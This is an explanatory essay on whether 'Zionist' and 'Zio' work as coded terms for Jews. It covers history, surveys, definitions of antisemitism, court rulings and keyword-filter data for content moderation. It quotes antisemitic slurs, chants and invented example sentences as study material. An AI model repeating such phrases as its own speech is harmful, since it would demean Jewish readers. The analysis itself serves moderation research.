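# “Zionist” as a stand-in for “Jew” in content moderation and AI classifiers

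## What does “Zionist” mean, and how can it stand in for “Jew”?

A Zionist is a supporter of Zionism, the movement that arose among European Jews in the late nineteenth century to create a Jewish national home in Palestine. Since 1948 the term has also covered support for the state of Israel. But some people use “Zionist” as a substitute for “Jew”. The difference matters to websites that moderate users' posts, because most large platforms forbid attacks on people for being Jewish but allow attacks on political movements. Human moderators still classify some of these posts, but classifiers and language models now handle many of them. AI assistants face the same ambiguity whenever a user types the word.

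### The senses of the word

The Oxford English Dictionary gives "Zionist" two senses, one for before Israel's founding in May 1948 and one for after. A Zionist was originally a supporter of the movement to re-establish a Jewish nation in Palestine. In 1920 many Jews, both religious and socialist, thought that plan wrong or hopeless. The word later came to mean a supporter of the development and protection of the state of Israel, which includes people who want the existing country to remain safe but have never thought of themselves as part of a movement. A Zionist in this sense may want Israel to annex the West Bank or to withdraw from it immediately.

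A person doesn't have to be Jewish to be a Zionist in either sense. Many evangelical Christians are Zionists on religious grounds, and Joe Biden, a Catholic, has called himself one for decades. Some ultra-Orthodox Jews reject Zionism because they believe a Jewish state must wait for the Messiah, and some secular Jews reject it on political grounds.

People use “Zionist” more loosely than dictionaries define it. Jonathan Guyer observed in The Guardian in 2024 that American critics who used to call their opponents “pro-Israel” had started to call them Zionists. Other speakers use the word for the Israeli government and army, for Israelis in general (including those who march against their government), or for Jews anywhere. The political use refers to adherents of the ideology or to the Israeli government and its supporters, while the coded use refers to Jews as such, whatever their politics.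 “Zionist” for “Israeli” fits neither use neatly. It does not refer to Jews as such, but platforms generally protect people by nationality as well, so an attack on Israelis under that name can break the same rule.

### Protected characteristics and proxy terms

Hate-speech rules prohibit attacks on people based on a list of protected characteristics. The list nearly always includes religion, ethnicity and nationality, but usually not political belief. People do not choose their ancestry, the argument goes, and should not have to give up their religion to avoid being attacked. Attacks on such groups have also often ended in violence. Political views are different because debate requires that opponents be free to attack them, even rudely. A platform that protected political belief would have to give the same protection to communists, nationalists and anti-Zionists.

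This reasoning fits religion poorly, because religion is also a belief. Legislators protect it anyway, partly because it tends to pass down in families and partly because religious minorities have been persecuted. For Jews, religion and ancestry overlap so much that the distinction between a belief and an inherited trait seldom matters. Laws also differ on whether they protect other beliefs. South Africa's Equality Act, which the Constitutional Court applied in *South African Human Rights Commission obo South African Jewish Board of Deputies* (2022), lists “conscience” and “belief” among its prohibited grounds, while the hate-speech exception in the country's constitution covers only race, ethnicity, gender and religion.

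Once a rule protects a group, a speaker who wants to attack that group has a reason to avoid its name. He can instead use a proxy term, another word that his audience understands to refer to the group. A good proxy also has an innocent meaning that he can claim he intended if challenged. "Globalist" and "Rothschild" have both been used this way. "Zionist" suits the purpose better than either because its innocent meaning is in constant use and many of the people it properly describes are Jews. When a reader sees a claim about "Zionists" that makes little sense about supporters of a policy but that he has heard before about Jews, he understands it to be about Jews. Some speakers use the word this way without any plan, because they have picked it up as a synonym for "Jew".

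Context usually shows how a sentence uses "Zionist." In the invented pairs below, the subject stays the same and the rest of the sentence changes.

| Political use | Coded use | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| “The Zionists quarrelled in 1903 over a British offer of land in East Africa.” | “The Zionists have run Europe's banks since the Middle Ages.” | There were no Zionists in the Middle Ages. |
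| “The Zionists in the Senate voted for the arms package.” | “The Zionists in the Senate changed their surnames so you wouldn't notice.” | A vote is evidence of politics, a surname of descent. |
| “Our new chair is a Zionist. She spoke for Israel in last week's debate.” | “Our new chair is a Zionist. She lights candles on Friday nights.” | The speaker's reason for applying the word is political in one case and religious in the other. |

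A sentence's hostility is a poor indicator of whether “Zionist” means “Jew”. “Zionists are always clever with money” is far milder than “Zionists are murderers” but much more likely to be about Jews. Some sentences contain no cue at all. The writer of “Zionists own the newspapers” may mean particular proprietors and their editorial lines, which is a claim one can check, or may be repeating the very old story that Jews control the press. To tell which, a moderator would have to look at the thread, the account or the audience.

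### The history of coded use

The conspiracy theory that Jews secretly control governments and banks is older than the Zionist movement. In the twentieth century, two groups of propagandists with almost nothing else in common began calling this supposed power “Zionist”.

The Soviet government voted for the partition of Palestine in 1947 and recognised Israel three days after it declared independence, but turned against Israel as it moved towards the United States. After Israel won the war of June 1967, the Soviet state press began a campaign portraying Zionism as a world threat. On 5 August, the newspaper Sovietskaya Latvia described Zionism as an international “Cosa Nostra” with a common centre, programme and funds. The third edition of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia (1969–1978) claimed that the World Zionist Organization had vast money and influenced or controlled much of the Western press.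 The historians Howard Sachar and Paul Johnson both compare this material to The Protocols of the Elders of Zion, the forged record of a Jewish plot to rule the world.

Trofim Kichko's career shows how the vocabulary could change while the content stayed the same. In 1963 he published *Judaism Without Embellishment*. After an outcry abroad, the Communist Party's Ideological Commission conceded in April 1964 that readers might take the book as antisemitic. By January 1968 the Ukrainian party was honouring him with a diploma, and that year he published *Judaism and Zionism*, which again portrayed Jews as a people bent on ruling others. Soviet officials denied throughout that any of this was antisemitic, and pointed to the Jews among their specialists on Zionism. Part of what they published was ordinary political argument. Lenin had called Zionism bourgeois nationalism long before, and that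 criticism need not be read as code for hostility to Jews.

The other propagandists were American neo-Nazis. One of their writers, Eric Thomson, coined “Zionist Occupation Government”, or ZOG, in a 1976 article. Believers hold that Jews secretly run the US government, and some of them say “Jewish Occupational Government” instead and mean the same thing. “Zionist” in this usage doesn't describe an official's views on Palestine. The phrase reached a wide public in December 1984, when The New York Times reported on the Order, a white-supremacist gang that committed crimes to pay for a war on “ZOG”. By the end of the decade, neo-Nazis in Scandinavia were applying it to their own governments. The short form “Zio” spread from the same American far right in the 1990s.

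Meanwhile, the political use of the word was also becoming more negative. According to the Canadian sociologist Robert Brym, Zionism's reputation in North America was at its highest between 1958, when Leon Uris published the novel *Exodus*, and the war of 1967. The phrase “Zionism is racism” became more common in printed books from 1968, and in 1975 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution to that effect, which it revoked in 1991. Critics of Israeli occupation and believers in a Jewish conspiracy were thus turning the same word into an insult in the same years, for different reasons, which is a large part of why a reader today cannot tell them apart by tone.

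### How Jews describe themselves

Because of that history, people may decline to call themselves Zionists even when the word fits. Brym reports that 94% of Canadian Jews support the existence of a Jewish state in Israel, but only 49% call themselves Zionists. So at least 45% hold roughly the belief that the dictionary defines as Zionism but do not use the name. Brym thinks the word's decline explains part of the gap.

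Mira Sucharov, a political scientist at Carleton University, tested different definitions of "Zionist" in a 2022 survey of American Jews. A majority identified as Zionists if the word meant supporting a Jewish and democratic state, but most said they would not if it meant privileging Jewish rights over the rights of non-Jews in Israel.

A newer American survey has figures close to Brym's, with an even wider gap. For its *Survey of Jewish Life since October 7*, the Jewish Federations of North America, an umbrella body for Jewish community charities, recruited 1,877 Jewish respondents by text message in March 2025 and weighted the answers. The results on the word “Zionist” came out in February 2026. The Forward reported that 88% of American Jews believe Israel has a right to exist as a Jewish, democratic state, but only 37% call themselves Zionists. *JFNA Survey Finds Just 37% of Jewish Americans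 Identify as Zionists* (Sasson, 2026) reports that another 8% chose “non-Zionist”, 7% chose “anti-Zionist”, and the remaining 48% chose none of these labels.

Jewish Insider (2026) reported that a third of young Jews describe themselves as anti-Zionist or non-Zionist. According to The Forward's *Jews who support Israel often do not identify as ‘Zionists’*, anti-Zionists make up 14% of young Jewish adults, twice their share of Jews overall. Even so, at least three-quarters of Jews in every age group accept Israel's right to exist as a Jewish and democratic state.

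The respondents also meant different things by Zionism. The Jerusalem Post reported that about 80% of the anti-Zionist Jews said Zionism includes supporting whatever Israel does, compared with about 15% of the self-described Zionists. Many of those who reject Zionism are therefore rejecting something that most Zionists say they do not believe. Mimi Kravetz, the Federations' chief impact officer, blames “definition creep”, a phrase quoted in the Berman Archive's *Documensch Digest* (2026). She told JNS, in *Fewer US Jews identify as Zionist, but support for Israel remains strong*, that the falling use of the label does not mean large numbers of Jews are turning against Israel's existence. Her organisation has an interest in that reading, though the 88% figure supports it.

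The 88% also needs careful interpretation, because agreeing that a country has a right to exist commits a person to rather little. Far fewer American Jews report a strong emotional attachment to Israel. In AP-NORC's *Among American Jews, views on Jewish identity and Israel vary by religiosity* (2026), 40% of religiously affiliated Jews called themselves very or extremely attached to Israel emotionally, compared with 11% of secular Jews.

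Both sides of the moderation dispute cite numbers like these. Those who want tighter rules cite the high figure, arguing that if nine in ten Jews are Zionists by belief, an attack on all Zionists is an attack on nearly all Jews, and a platform that permits it permits abuse of Jews. Those who want looser rules cite the low figure. They argue that if barely more than a third of American Jews call themselves Zionists, and some actively oppose Zionism, then treating “Zionist” as another word for “Jew” makes the same conflation that antisemites make.

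I would not put much weight on either inference. The surveys measure the share of Jews who are Zionists, but guessing that an unknown “Zionist” in a post is a Jew requires the share of Zionists who are Jewish, which depends on how many Christians and others one counts. Even a correct figure would only describe who belongs to the group. In the sentence about surnames in the table above, the speaker means Jews regardless of the survey results. The surveys are relevant to harm, because they help show how many Jewish readers will take an attack on “Zionists” personally.

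### Two definitions of antisemitism

Moderators and researchers who need a standard for the coded use mostly turn to one of two documents. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted its working definition in 2016. It describes antisemitism as a certain perception of Jews, which may take the form of hatred towards them, and adds eleven examples, several of them about Israel. None of the examples contains the word “Zionist”, but some are directly relevant to it. One is the myth of a world Jewish conspiracy or of Jewish control over the media, the economy or government, and another is holding Jews collectively responsible for what Israel does. The most disputed is denying the Jewish people their right to self-determination, for instance by claiming that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour. IHRA adds that context matters and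 that criticism of Israel like that levelled at any other country is not antisemitic.

Scholars of antisemitism, Jewish history and the Middle East wrote the Jerusalem Declaration in 2021 as an alternative to the IHRA definition. It defines antisemitism as discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews, and adds fifteen guidelines. According to the guidelines, antisemitism can be coded, as in the claim that the Rothschilds control the world, and identifying coded speech is a matter of context and judgement. But the guidelines also list things that are not antisemitic on their face, including criticising or opposing Zionism as a form of nationalism.

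Both the IHRA definition and the Jerusalem Declaration would treat a post claiming that Zionists secretly run the world's banks as antisemitic. They differ on “Zionism is racism”. Many people who apply the IHRA definition would count that sentence as antisemitic under its example about denying Jews self-determination, whereas the Jerusalem Declaration would not unless something else in the context showed that it was aimed at Jews. The definition given to moderators, or to the people who label a classifier's training data, therefore determines how a good many posts are classified.

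### Curse word or ideology

The two definitions reflect a disagreement about how people use the word in practice. The British sociologist David Hirsh argues that “Zionism” often functions as an “antisemitic curse word”. In his account, hostile speakers use it to express the mixture of contempt and fear that older words for Jews expressed before they fell into disgrace, rather than to describe what actual Zionists think. On this view, the dictionary definition is no defence for using the word this way.

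Opponents of Zionism reply that they need a name for the ideology they oppose. For Palestinians in particular, Zionism is the programme under which they or their grandparents lost their homes, and a rule that treats the word as suspect makes it harder for them to state that complaint. The American scholar Saree Makdisi told The Guardian in 2024 that people who think of Zionism now look at Gaza and see the wish for an ethnically exclusive state. On his account, any bad connotations the word has acquired come from what has happened in its name.

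Both can be right about different speakers, and Hirsh's “often” allows for that. His argument is strong where “Zionist” no longer has any connection to anyone's opinions, as in ZOG. It is much weaker against a speaker who names a policy and blames its supporters. Telling the two uses apart requires looking at each case, as judges have been doing in public.

### What courts have made of the word

Hirsh gave expert evidence in the South African case. In 2009 Bongani Masuku, then head of international relations at the trade union federation COSATU, wrote online that Zionists belonged to the era of “their Friend Hitler” and that every Zionist must drink bitter medicine. A month later, at a university rally, he made three more threatening statements about Israel's supporters. Masuku said he had attacked Zionists, not Jews.

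The three courts disagreed about whether the statements targeted Jews. The Equality Court reasoned that most people likely to support Zionism are Jewish, so the remarks targeted Jews, as GroundUp reported in *Condemning Israel is not hate speech, Appeal Court finds*. The Supreme Court of Appeal consulted a dictionary, found that Judaism and Zionism are not synonyms, and classed all four statements as political speech. In 2022 the Constitutional Court of South Africa held that the online post was hate speech and ordered an apology. It did not reach the same result on the rally statements, where the judges were unsure whether a reasonable person would have understood them to refer to Jews, according to FOR SA's *Hate Speech*, a summary by a South African religious-freedom group. The legal blog Constitutionally Speaking objected that the mention of Hitler had turned a vicious attack on Zionists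 into an attack on Jews. Contextual cues can change a statement's target in this way, but whether this one was strong enough to do so is an open question.

The fullest treatment of this question is the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Wertheim v Haddad* (2025). William Haddad, a preacher in Sydney, gave three lectures, a sermon and an interview in November 2023, all of which went online. Two leaders of the Executive Council of Australian Jewry sued under section 18C of the Racial Discrimination Act, which makes it unlawful to offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate people in public because of their race, colour or national or ethnic origin. For each speech, Justice Stewart asked what an ordinary, reasonable listener would understand it to convey about Jews.

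The lectures, “The Jews of Al Madina”, failed that test. Haddad moved between Jewish tribes of the seventh century and Jews today, and attributed the same vices to both. His lawyers suggested that some passages were only about Zionists or Jews in Israel. But Haddad had ruled out that reading himself when he told his audience not to object that the culprits were Zionists rather than Jews, since there had been no Zionists at the time of the Prophet.

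Justice Stewart reached a different conclusion about the sermon, “Murdered by Israel”, in which Haddad spoke of media outlets owned by “Zionist entities” and of a future Palestine cleansed of “the filth of the Zionists”. He found that a reasonable listener would hear attacks on Israel, its army and Zionists, and nothing about Jews in general. He took the same view of a remark in the interview about media owned by “the Zionists”. In its summary, the Federal Court of Australia wrote that such a listener knows that not all Jews are Zionists and that disparaging Zionism means disparaging “a philosophy or ideology and not a race or ethnic group”. The court also wrote there that blaming Jews for the actions of Israel is antisemitic.

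In its July 2024 rule, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, treats certain themes, including media control and filth, as signs of an attack on Jews. A Meta moderator might well remove sentences that the judge let pass, because the moderator would be enforcing a list of themes, while the court was deciding whether the applicants had proved a particular meaning.

The judge read the second and third lectures in light of the first because they formed a series for one audience. He did not read the sermon that way because its audience was largely different and it had a different purpose, though he accepted that someone who had heard the first lecture might conclude that “Zionists” in the sermon meant all Jews. Platforms face the same choice when they decide whether to read a post in light of the user's earlier posts. Judging each post alone lets a user explain once that “Zionists” means Jews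 and then use the word freely, while considering the account's history can lead to different results for identical posts by two users.

The Australian position is also unsettled. In *Toltz v Riemer* (2025), staff and students at the University of Sydney sued a lecturer in the Federal Court of Australia over a series of posts about “Zionists”. They argued that the word, properly understood, refers to at least a majority of Jewish and Israeli people in Australia. The university asked Justice Kennett to dismiss the claims against it without a trial. He agreed that an ordinary reader can tell criticism of Zionism from disparagement of Jews, but held that Justice Stewart's finding concerned one speech in one setting. Evidence at a trial might show that the lecturer's words carry particular “significations or resonances” for reasonable Jewish or Israeli readers, so he let the claim go on, while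 warning that the argument might still fail. However, he struck out the allegation that Zionists are “predominantly” Jewish or Israeli, because the applicants had made it about Zionists worldwide.

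## Is “Zio” a slur?

In the court cases, judges had to work out from the rest of each speech whom the speaker meant by “Zionists”. Several newspapers and Jewish organisations now call the shortened form “Zio” an antisemitic slur outright. If they are right, a moderator reviewing a post that contains “Zio” doesn't need to ask what the writer thinks about Israel.

### Slurs and proxy terms

A slur expresses contempt for a group in whatever sentence it appears. “Our neighbour isn't a kike” insults Jews even though it denies that the word applies to the neighbour, and rephrasing it as a question doesn't remove the insult. A proxy term doesn't have this effect by itself. “Our neighbour isn't a Zionist” is an ordinary remark about someone's politics unless something else in the post points to Jews. Moderators therefore need context to recognise a proxy term, whereas they can recognise a slur from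 the word alone.

Philosophers of language disagree about why slurs work this way. Some think contempt is part of the word's meaning. Others think that anyone who uses the word is defying the group's known objection to it. On a third account, a speaker who chooses the hostile word over the neutral one aligns himself with the people known for using it. Which account is right hardly matters for old slurs, but it matters more for a new word, whose users may know nothing about who else uses it.

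“Zio” sounds contemptuous even in a denial such as “Our neighbour isn't a Zio.” “Commie” also stays contemptuous in denials and questions, but hate-speech rules generally don't prohibit it. “Zio” is a slur in the sense relevant to those rules only if it conveys contempt for Jews or Israelis, and not just for people who hold a certain opinion. Those who call it antisemitic mostly base the claim on the word's origin.

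### David Duke's prefix

David Duke, a former leader of the Ku Klux Klan, made the word famous. In July 2017, The Forward's *How Chicago Dyke March Used ‘Zio’* reported that a search of his radio archive found 359 uses of “Zio” in episode descriptions since January 2012. One description can contain several uses, so some later accounts are wrong to report this as 359 episodes. A search of his website returned 264 pages of results going back to 2002. Both figures are rough because a search for “Zio” may also pick up “Zionist”.

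How Duke used the word is better evidence than how often he used it. After the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, he blamed the “Zio masters of the media” for the deaths. He also wrote of “Zio control of Hollywood”. One of his videos, about CNN, Goldman Sachs and “the Zio Matrix”, had more than 1.8 million views on YouTube by the summer of 2017, according to Feldman's *Chicago Dyke March Tweets ‘Zio Tears’*. In Jewish Journal's *Why Are Progressives Using an Anti-Semitic Slur Coined by the KKK?* (2019), Aryeh Tuchman of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, explained that the word is attractive because readers understand that the writer is talking about Jews, and because it is useful on sites that might take down an openly anti-Jewish comment.

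Duke and his circle mostly attach “Zio” to the front of other words. *Who're You Calling a "Zio"?* (Philologos, 2016), a column by a pseudonymous writer on Jewish languages, lists “Zio-economics”, “Zio-psychology” and “Zio-Communism” among the entries on Duke's WikiZio site. “Zio-Communism” makes sense as the old accusation that Jews were behind communism, with the word “Jew” taken out, but very little sense as a comment on Zionism, which the largest communist state spent years denouncing.

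The claim that the Klan coined the word is harder to support. Philologos traced “Zio” back to “Zionazi”, which vandals had painted on a wall at the State University of New York at Binghamton by the end of the 1980s, well before Duke's campaign. He also noticed that the Klan usually uses “Zio-” as a prefix, whereas British speakers use “Zio” as a noun for a person. Some British speakers may have shortened “Zionist” independently, the way people shorten “Trotskyist” to “Trot”. None of these accounts documents the word passing from Duke's website to a left-wing meeting, so it is safer to say that he popularised the word than that he invented it.

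### Labour and the student left

The British argument about “Zio” began in February 2016, when Alex Chalmers resigned as co-chair of the Oxford University Labour Club. He complained that members were using the term casually, and described it as a word for Jews usually confined to Klan websites. Soon afterwards, a candidate to lead the students' union at the London School of Economics said his opponents wanted to make the school “Zio again”. He apologised and said he hadn't known about the word's far-right associations.

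In April Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the Labour Party, commissioned an inquiry into antisemitism in the party from Shami Chakrabarti, a former head of the civil-liberties group Liberty. In her report of 30 June, she put “Zio” beside a slur for people of Pakistani descent and wrote that such epithets “should have no place in Labour party discourse”, as quoted in The Independent's *Labour antisemitism report tells members to stop using ‘Hitler, Nazi and Holocaust metaphors’*. Corbyn called “Zio” “a vile epithet” at the report's launch.

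Chakrabarti advised party members to drop “Zio” altogether, but to take care in how they used “Zionist”. According to Middle East Eye's *Labour anti-Semitism inquiry calls for tightening of anti-racism rules*, she advised critics of Israel to use the full word “advisedly, carefully and never euphemistically or as part of personal abuse”. Her guidance thus distinguished a slur from a proxy term. The Jewish Chronicle's *Chakrabarti misses the key problem*, a harsh review of her report, faulted her for failing to explain how left-wing antisemitism works, but counted her treatment of “Zio” as a racial epithet among the things she had made clear.

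That October, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee distinguished less sharply between “Zio” and “Zionist”. In conclusions reprinted in Labour Affairs' *Antisemitism in the UK* (2016), the MPs objected to “Zionist” “(or worse, ‘Zio’)” as a term of abuse. They wanted investigators to regard either word as inflammatory and potentially antisemitic when a speaker used it in an accusatory or abusive way. The MPs accepted that Zionism is a proper subject for debate. They advised people who only meant to criticise Israel's policies to say “the Israeli Government” instead of “Zionists”, but that advice doesn't help people who object to Zionism itself.

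### The march, the chant and the podcast

The best-known American case involves the Chicago Dyke March, a left-wing lesbian march that excluded women carrying Pride flags with a Star of David in June 2017. The following month, an article reported that the Jewish journalist who had covered the story for a local paper had lost her reporting duties. The organisers then tweeted: “Zio tears replenish my electrolytes!” When critics brought up the Klan, the organisers first replied that it was outrageous to compare queer people of colour to it. Israel Hayom's *Chicago's Dyke March doubles down on anti-Zionist stance* (2018) recounts that they deleted the tweet the next day and said they “definitely didn't know the violent history of the term”. They explained that they had meant “Zionist/white tears”.

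That correction removed the slur, but “tears” still referred, at least in part, to people who objected to the exclusion of a Jewish symbol. A moderator could have removed the first version for using “Zio”, but would have had to know about the flags and the reporter to decide whether “Zionist tears” referred to anyone's politics.

At a London protest in October 2025, an Oxford student led the chant “Gaza, Gaza make us proud, put the Zios in the ground.” The Metropolitan Police investigated the student, and the university strongly condemned the chant. The chant would still call for people's deaths if it said “Zionists” instead of “Zios”, so a platform could remove it as a call for violence without deciding what “Zio” means.

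Bowen Yang, by contrast, used the word in a sentence that was not otherwise abusive. On 14 October 2026 the comedian and his co-host were talking on their podcast, Las Culturistas, about the singer Regina Spektor, who is Jewish and has publicly supported Israel. Their guest, the director Edy Modica, described her as “a little Israel hardcore”, and Yang added, “Yeah, she's Zio,” according to TheWrap's *Bowen Yang Apologizes for Antisemitic Remark About Regina Spektor*. A clip spread in November and drew criticism from the ADL and others. Morgan's *SNL alum Bowen Yang apologises for using an anti-Semitic slur* reports that on 20 November Yang apologised for using the word “without knowing its anti-Semitic history” and said he was upset to have picked up language that the far right had popularised. He did not retract his political views, and shortly afterwards posted, “At the same time, Free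 Palestine.”

### Speakers who mean the politics

If Yang had used “Zionist” instead of “Zio”, the remark would have been an ordinary example of the political use. Other speakers defend the short form as political. The Scottish Palestine Solidarity Campaign was criticised in 2018 for using it on Facebook. Jewish News' *Scottish Palestine group criticised for ‘zio’ jibe* reports that the group's leader, Mick Napier, said he used “zio” out of hostility to the ideology of Zionism and that nobody should confuse it with a racist epithet. Jewish opponents of Zionism have used the word too, and Labour expelled one of them in 2018 over allegations that included using it.

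Napier accepts that “Zio” is contemptuous but disputes that it targets Jews. The word's origins with Duke aren't enough to refute him, because words can lose their original associations. If most people who now say “Zio” mean supporters of Israel, it may be turning into something like “commie”. Tuchman, whose employer has every reason to take a hard line, allowed for some of this in 2019. He called “Zio” a slur “in some communities”, but said that it doesn't necessarily have the same antisemitic connotation when a left-wing critic of Israel uses it, unless that person is also using it as a mask. It would help to know how readily left-wing speakers call Christian Zionists “Zios”, but none of these commentators offers a count. If those speakers reserve the word for Jews, Napier's account is hard to defend.

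Another plausible defence is ignorance. The student candidate in 2016, the march organisers in 2017 and Yang in 2026 all said they hadn't known the word's history, and someone who hears “Zio” only from other critics of Israel has little reason to suspect it. Not knowing the history affects how much to blame the speaker, but a Jewish listener who associates the word with Duke can still be insulted by it.

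Not every Jew is offended by “Zio”. Philologos wrote that it is short for “Zionist”, and that as a Zionist he saw no reason to be upset by an accurate description. He anticipated the objection that non-Zionist Jews were now being called “Zios” too, but he welcomed this because it might make them realise they had the same enemies as other Jews. “It's time Jews understood that, like it or not, they're all Zios,” he concluded. His acceptance of the label therefore rests on the belief that people who use it against Jews don't care about their politics, which is the main reason for calling it a slur.

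On balance “Zio” is a slur, though a less settled one than the word Chakrabarti put next to it. Its most influential user meant Jews by it, many of its targets understand it that way, and it expresses contempt regardless of the rest of the sentence. Platforms also have a more practical reason to ban it. Users can make any political point with “Zionist” instead, so a ban would remove the contempt without preventing them from expressing an opinion. This argument would fail for “Zionist” itself, which has no equally convenient substitute.

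### “ZioNazi” and other compounds

Most of the abuse in “ZioNazi” comes from “Nazi”. “Zio” identifies the target, and it can be as ambiguous as “Zionist”. At Binghamton the context made it clear enough that the target was Jews, because “Zionazi racist” appeared near the Jewish Student Union with “Kill Kikes” on the fiftieth anniversary of Kristallnacht, the Nazi pogrom of November 1938. In 2017 Labour suspended an election candidate for using “ZioNazi” in a post criticising Israel, where the target was less obviously Jews as such. In 2021 a South African media outlet applied “Zio-Nazi” to Jewish organisations in that country, and the Holocaust historian Yehuda Bauer called it hate speech.

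Philologos thinks “ZioNazi” replaced “Judeo-Nazi”, which the Israeli professor Yeshayahu Leibowitz, an Orthodox Jew, coined after the 1967 war to describe Israel's rule over the occupied territories. Philologos thinks people who hate Jews switched to “Zio” for cover, which may well explain some of the change. But Leibowitz was attacking an occupation, even though his term included “Judeo”, so the origin of “ZioNazi” doesn't show that its users mean Jews in general.

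The two definitions of antisemitism also differ on comparisons between Israeli policy and that of the Nazis. The IHRA definition includes them among its examples of antisemitism, while the Jerusalem Declaration has no matching guideline. A moderator following the IHRA definition would probably count “ZioNazi army” as antisemitic. One following the Jerusalem Declaration would want to know more, though both could assume that the term is an insult. Compounds such as “Zio-media” are easier to judge because they attach the label to something Jews have long been accused of controlling.

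### Putting “Zio” on a word list

A slur doesn't depend on context, so a platform can put it on a list and have software find every post that contains it. “Zionist” couldn't go on such a list without also catching a lot of history, news and ordinary political argument. Meta, Twitch and TikTok all prohibit slurs against protected groups, but it isn't publicly known whether any of them lists “Zio” as one. Keeping the lists secret stops users from learning which spellings to avoid, but it also means that someone like Yang couldn't have looked the word up in a platform's rules.

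A word list's entry for "Zio" has to be limited by language, because "zio" is Italian for "uncle". Matching the three letters anywhere in a word will also flag "Zion" and "Zionist", while matching only the whole word will miss "Zios" and "ZioNazi" unless someone adds them.

The larger difficulty is that people mention slurs as well as use them. Chakrabarti's ruling and Corbyn's condemnation of the word both contain it. As the Yang clip spread, Amy Spitalnick, head of the Jewish Council for Public Affairs, began her criticism by naming the slur and explaining where it came from. In the same month, a Norwich councillor said that someone in the public gallery had called her a “Zio” during a debate on antisemitism. A filter that deleted every match would remove all of these, along with Philologos calling himself a “Zio”. It would do worst during a scandal, when a larger share of the posts containing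 the word are likely to be quoting or condemning it. Platforms therefore need exceptions for quotation, reporting, condemnation and self-description, and a person or model has to read each flagged post to apply them.

A list is also easy to evade. A user whose post is removed for saying “Zio” can write “Zionist” instead, as the march organisers did, and the moderator must again work out whom the user means.

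## How often is “Zionist” used to mean “Jew” online?

Whether a platform should send every post containing “Zionist” to a reviewer depends on how many of those posts use the word to mean “Jew”. If one in a hundred does, reviewers will mostly read ordinary political posts. If most do, the word is a useful warning sign, even though it can't go on a list of slurs.

To estimate figures like this, researchers search a platform for posts containing a keyword and pick some at random. Trained annotators then label each post as antisemitic or not under a written definition, and the researchers count the labels. The keyword determines which posts can be counted, and the definition often determines how disputed posts are labeled.

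Most of these studies count antisemitic posts, and not all of those use “Zionist” to mean “Jew.” For example, an annotator following the IHRA definition would probably label “The Zionists in the Knesset run Gaza the way the Nazis ran Warsaw” antisemitic because of the Nazi comparison, even though “Zionists” here refers to Israeli politicians. So even if a large share of the posts containing a keyword are antisemitic, that doesn't prove that the people using it mean Jews as such.

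### The Indiana dataset

Jikeli, Karali and colleagues at Indiana University labelled 6,941 English tweets from January 2019 to December 2021 for *Antisemitic Messages?* (2023). They searched a university archive that holds 10% of all live tweets, running 14 searches for “Jews”, “Israel”, “kikes” or “ZioNazi” (including its plural) in different periods. From each search they took 2,000 tweets at random, discarded those no longer online or not in English, and kept up to 500. They repeated this for four of the searches, giving 18 samples in total. This method excluded tweets that Twitter had already removed, so the dataset may understate how much antisemitism users originally posted.

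Eight annotators worked on the samples, two to each. All had taken a university course on antisemitism or done research on it. They could view each tweet on Twitter, with its images, links and replies, and they rated it as confidently or probably antisemitic, confidently or probably not, or “don't know”. Anyone who chose an antisemitic rating had to select the part of the IHRA definition that applied. Annotators had to follow the definition even if they thought it gave the wrong answer, but they could tick a box to record that they disagreed. The published dataset has only two labels, and counts “don't know” as not antisemitic.

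The IHRA definition is too brief to use alone for labelling tweets. For example, it refers to classic stereotypes of Jews without listing them. The annotators used a longer guideline from *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content. Towards an Applicable Definition of Antisemitism* (Jikeli, Cavar and Miehling, 2019), which lists the stereotypes. Under this guideline, annotators judge what a message conveys in its context and ignore the sender's motives. The paper gives the example of a bot that tweets random lines of Shakespeare, one of which describes a Jew as “not worth the name of a Christian”. Nobody intended anything by the tweet, but a reader might still take from it that Jews rank below Christians. Justice Stewart took a similar approach in the Haddad case when he asked what a reasonable listener would understand. An annotator who applies this approach to “Zionist” doesn't have to prove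 that the sender secretly meant Jews.

### How far the annotators agreed

Before the annotators discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.66 on a measure called Cohen's kappa. Two people who label tweets at random will agree on some of them by luck, and kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two annotators always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. If each annotator labels 18% of tweets antisemitic, the share in the finished dataset, they would agree on about 70% of tweets by chance (0.18 × 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.82). A kappa of 0.66 would then mean they agreed on about 90%.

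The agreement rate overstates how well the annotators agree on which tweets are antisemitic, because most of the agreement is about tweets that are obviously harmless. In this example, both annotators would flag the same 13% of tweets, and each would flag another 5% that the other would not. They would disagree about more than four in ten of the tweets that either of them considered antisemitic.

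Each pair then discussed its disagreements. Some came from tiredness, others from missing the context or overlooking part of a message. The pairs settled nearly all of them, and the team left out the tweets on which a pair still disagreed. Jikeli and colleagues doubt that kappa suits this kind of work, since it falls when nearly all the tweets in a sample have the same label, and is almost 1 after discussion by design. Leaving out the unresolved tweets makes the labels more reliable, but a moderator would presumably need the most help with those tweets.

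Untrained readers did much worse. Students in an undergraduate class labelled four samples from an earlier stage of the project, and only 21% to 46% of the tweets they flagged were antisemitic according to the final labels, compared with 76% to 100% for the experts before discussion. The comparison favours the experts because they decided the final labels, but the students still flagged too many tweets, probably because they had trouble telling tweets that condemn antisemitism from tweets that express it. A platform that relies on users' complaints can expect some of the same mistakes.

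### What a keyword filter would get wrong

The last column shows how many tweets a platform would wrongly remove if it deleted every tweet containing the keyword, assuming that the platform's rule matches the IHRA definition.

| Search keyword | Tweets | Antisemitic | Share antisemitic | Wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| “Jews” | 4,605 | 483 | 11% | 4,122 |
| “Israel” | 1,524 | 203 | 13% | 1,321 |
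| “kikes” | 283 | 97 | 34% | 186 |
| “ZioNazi” | 529 | 467 | 88% | 62 |

A filter for “Jews” would delete more than eight acceptable tweets for each antisemitic one. Many of those acceptable tweets would be about the Holocaust or attacks on Jews. A filter for “ZioNazi” would do better, but about one in nine tweets it deleted would be acceptable.

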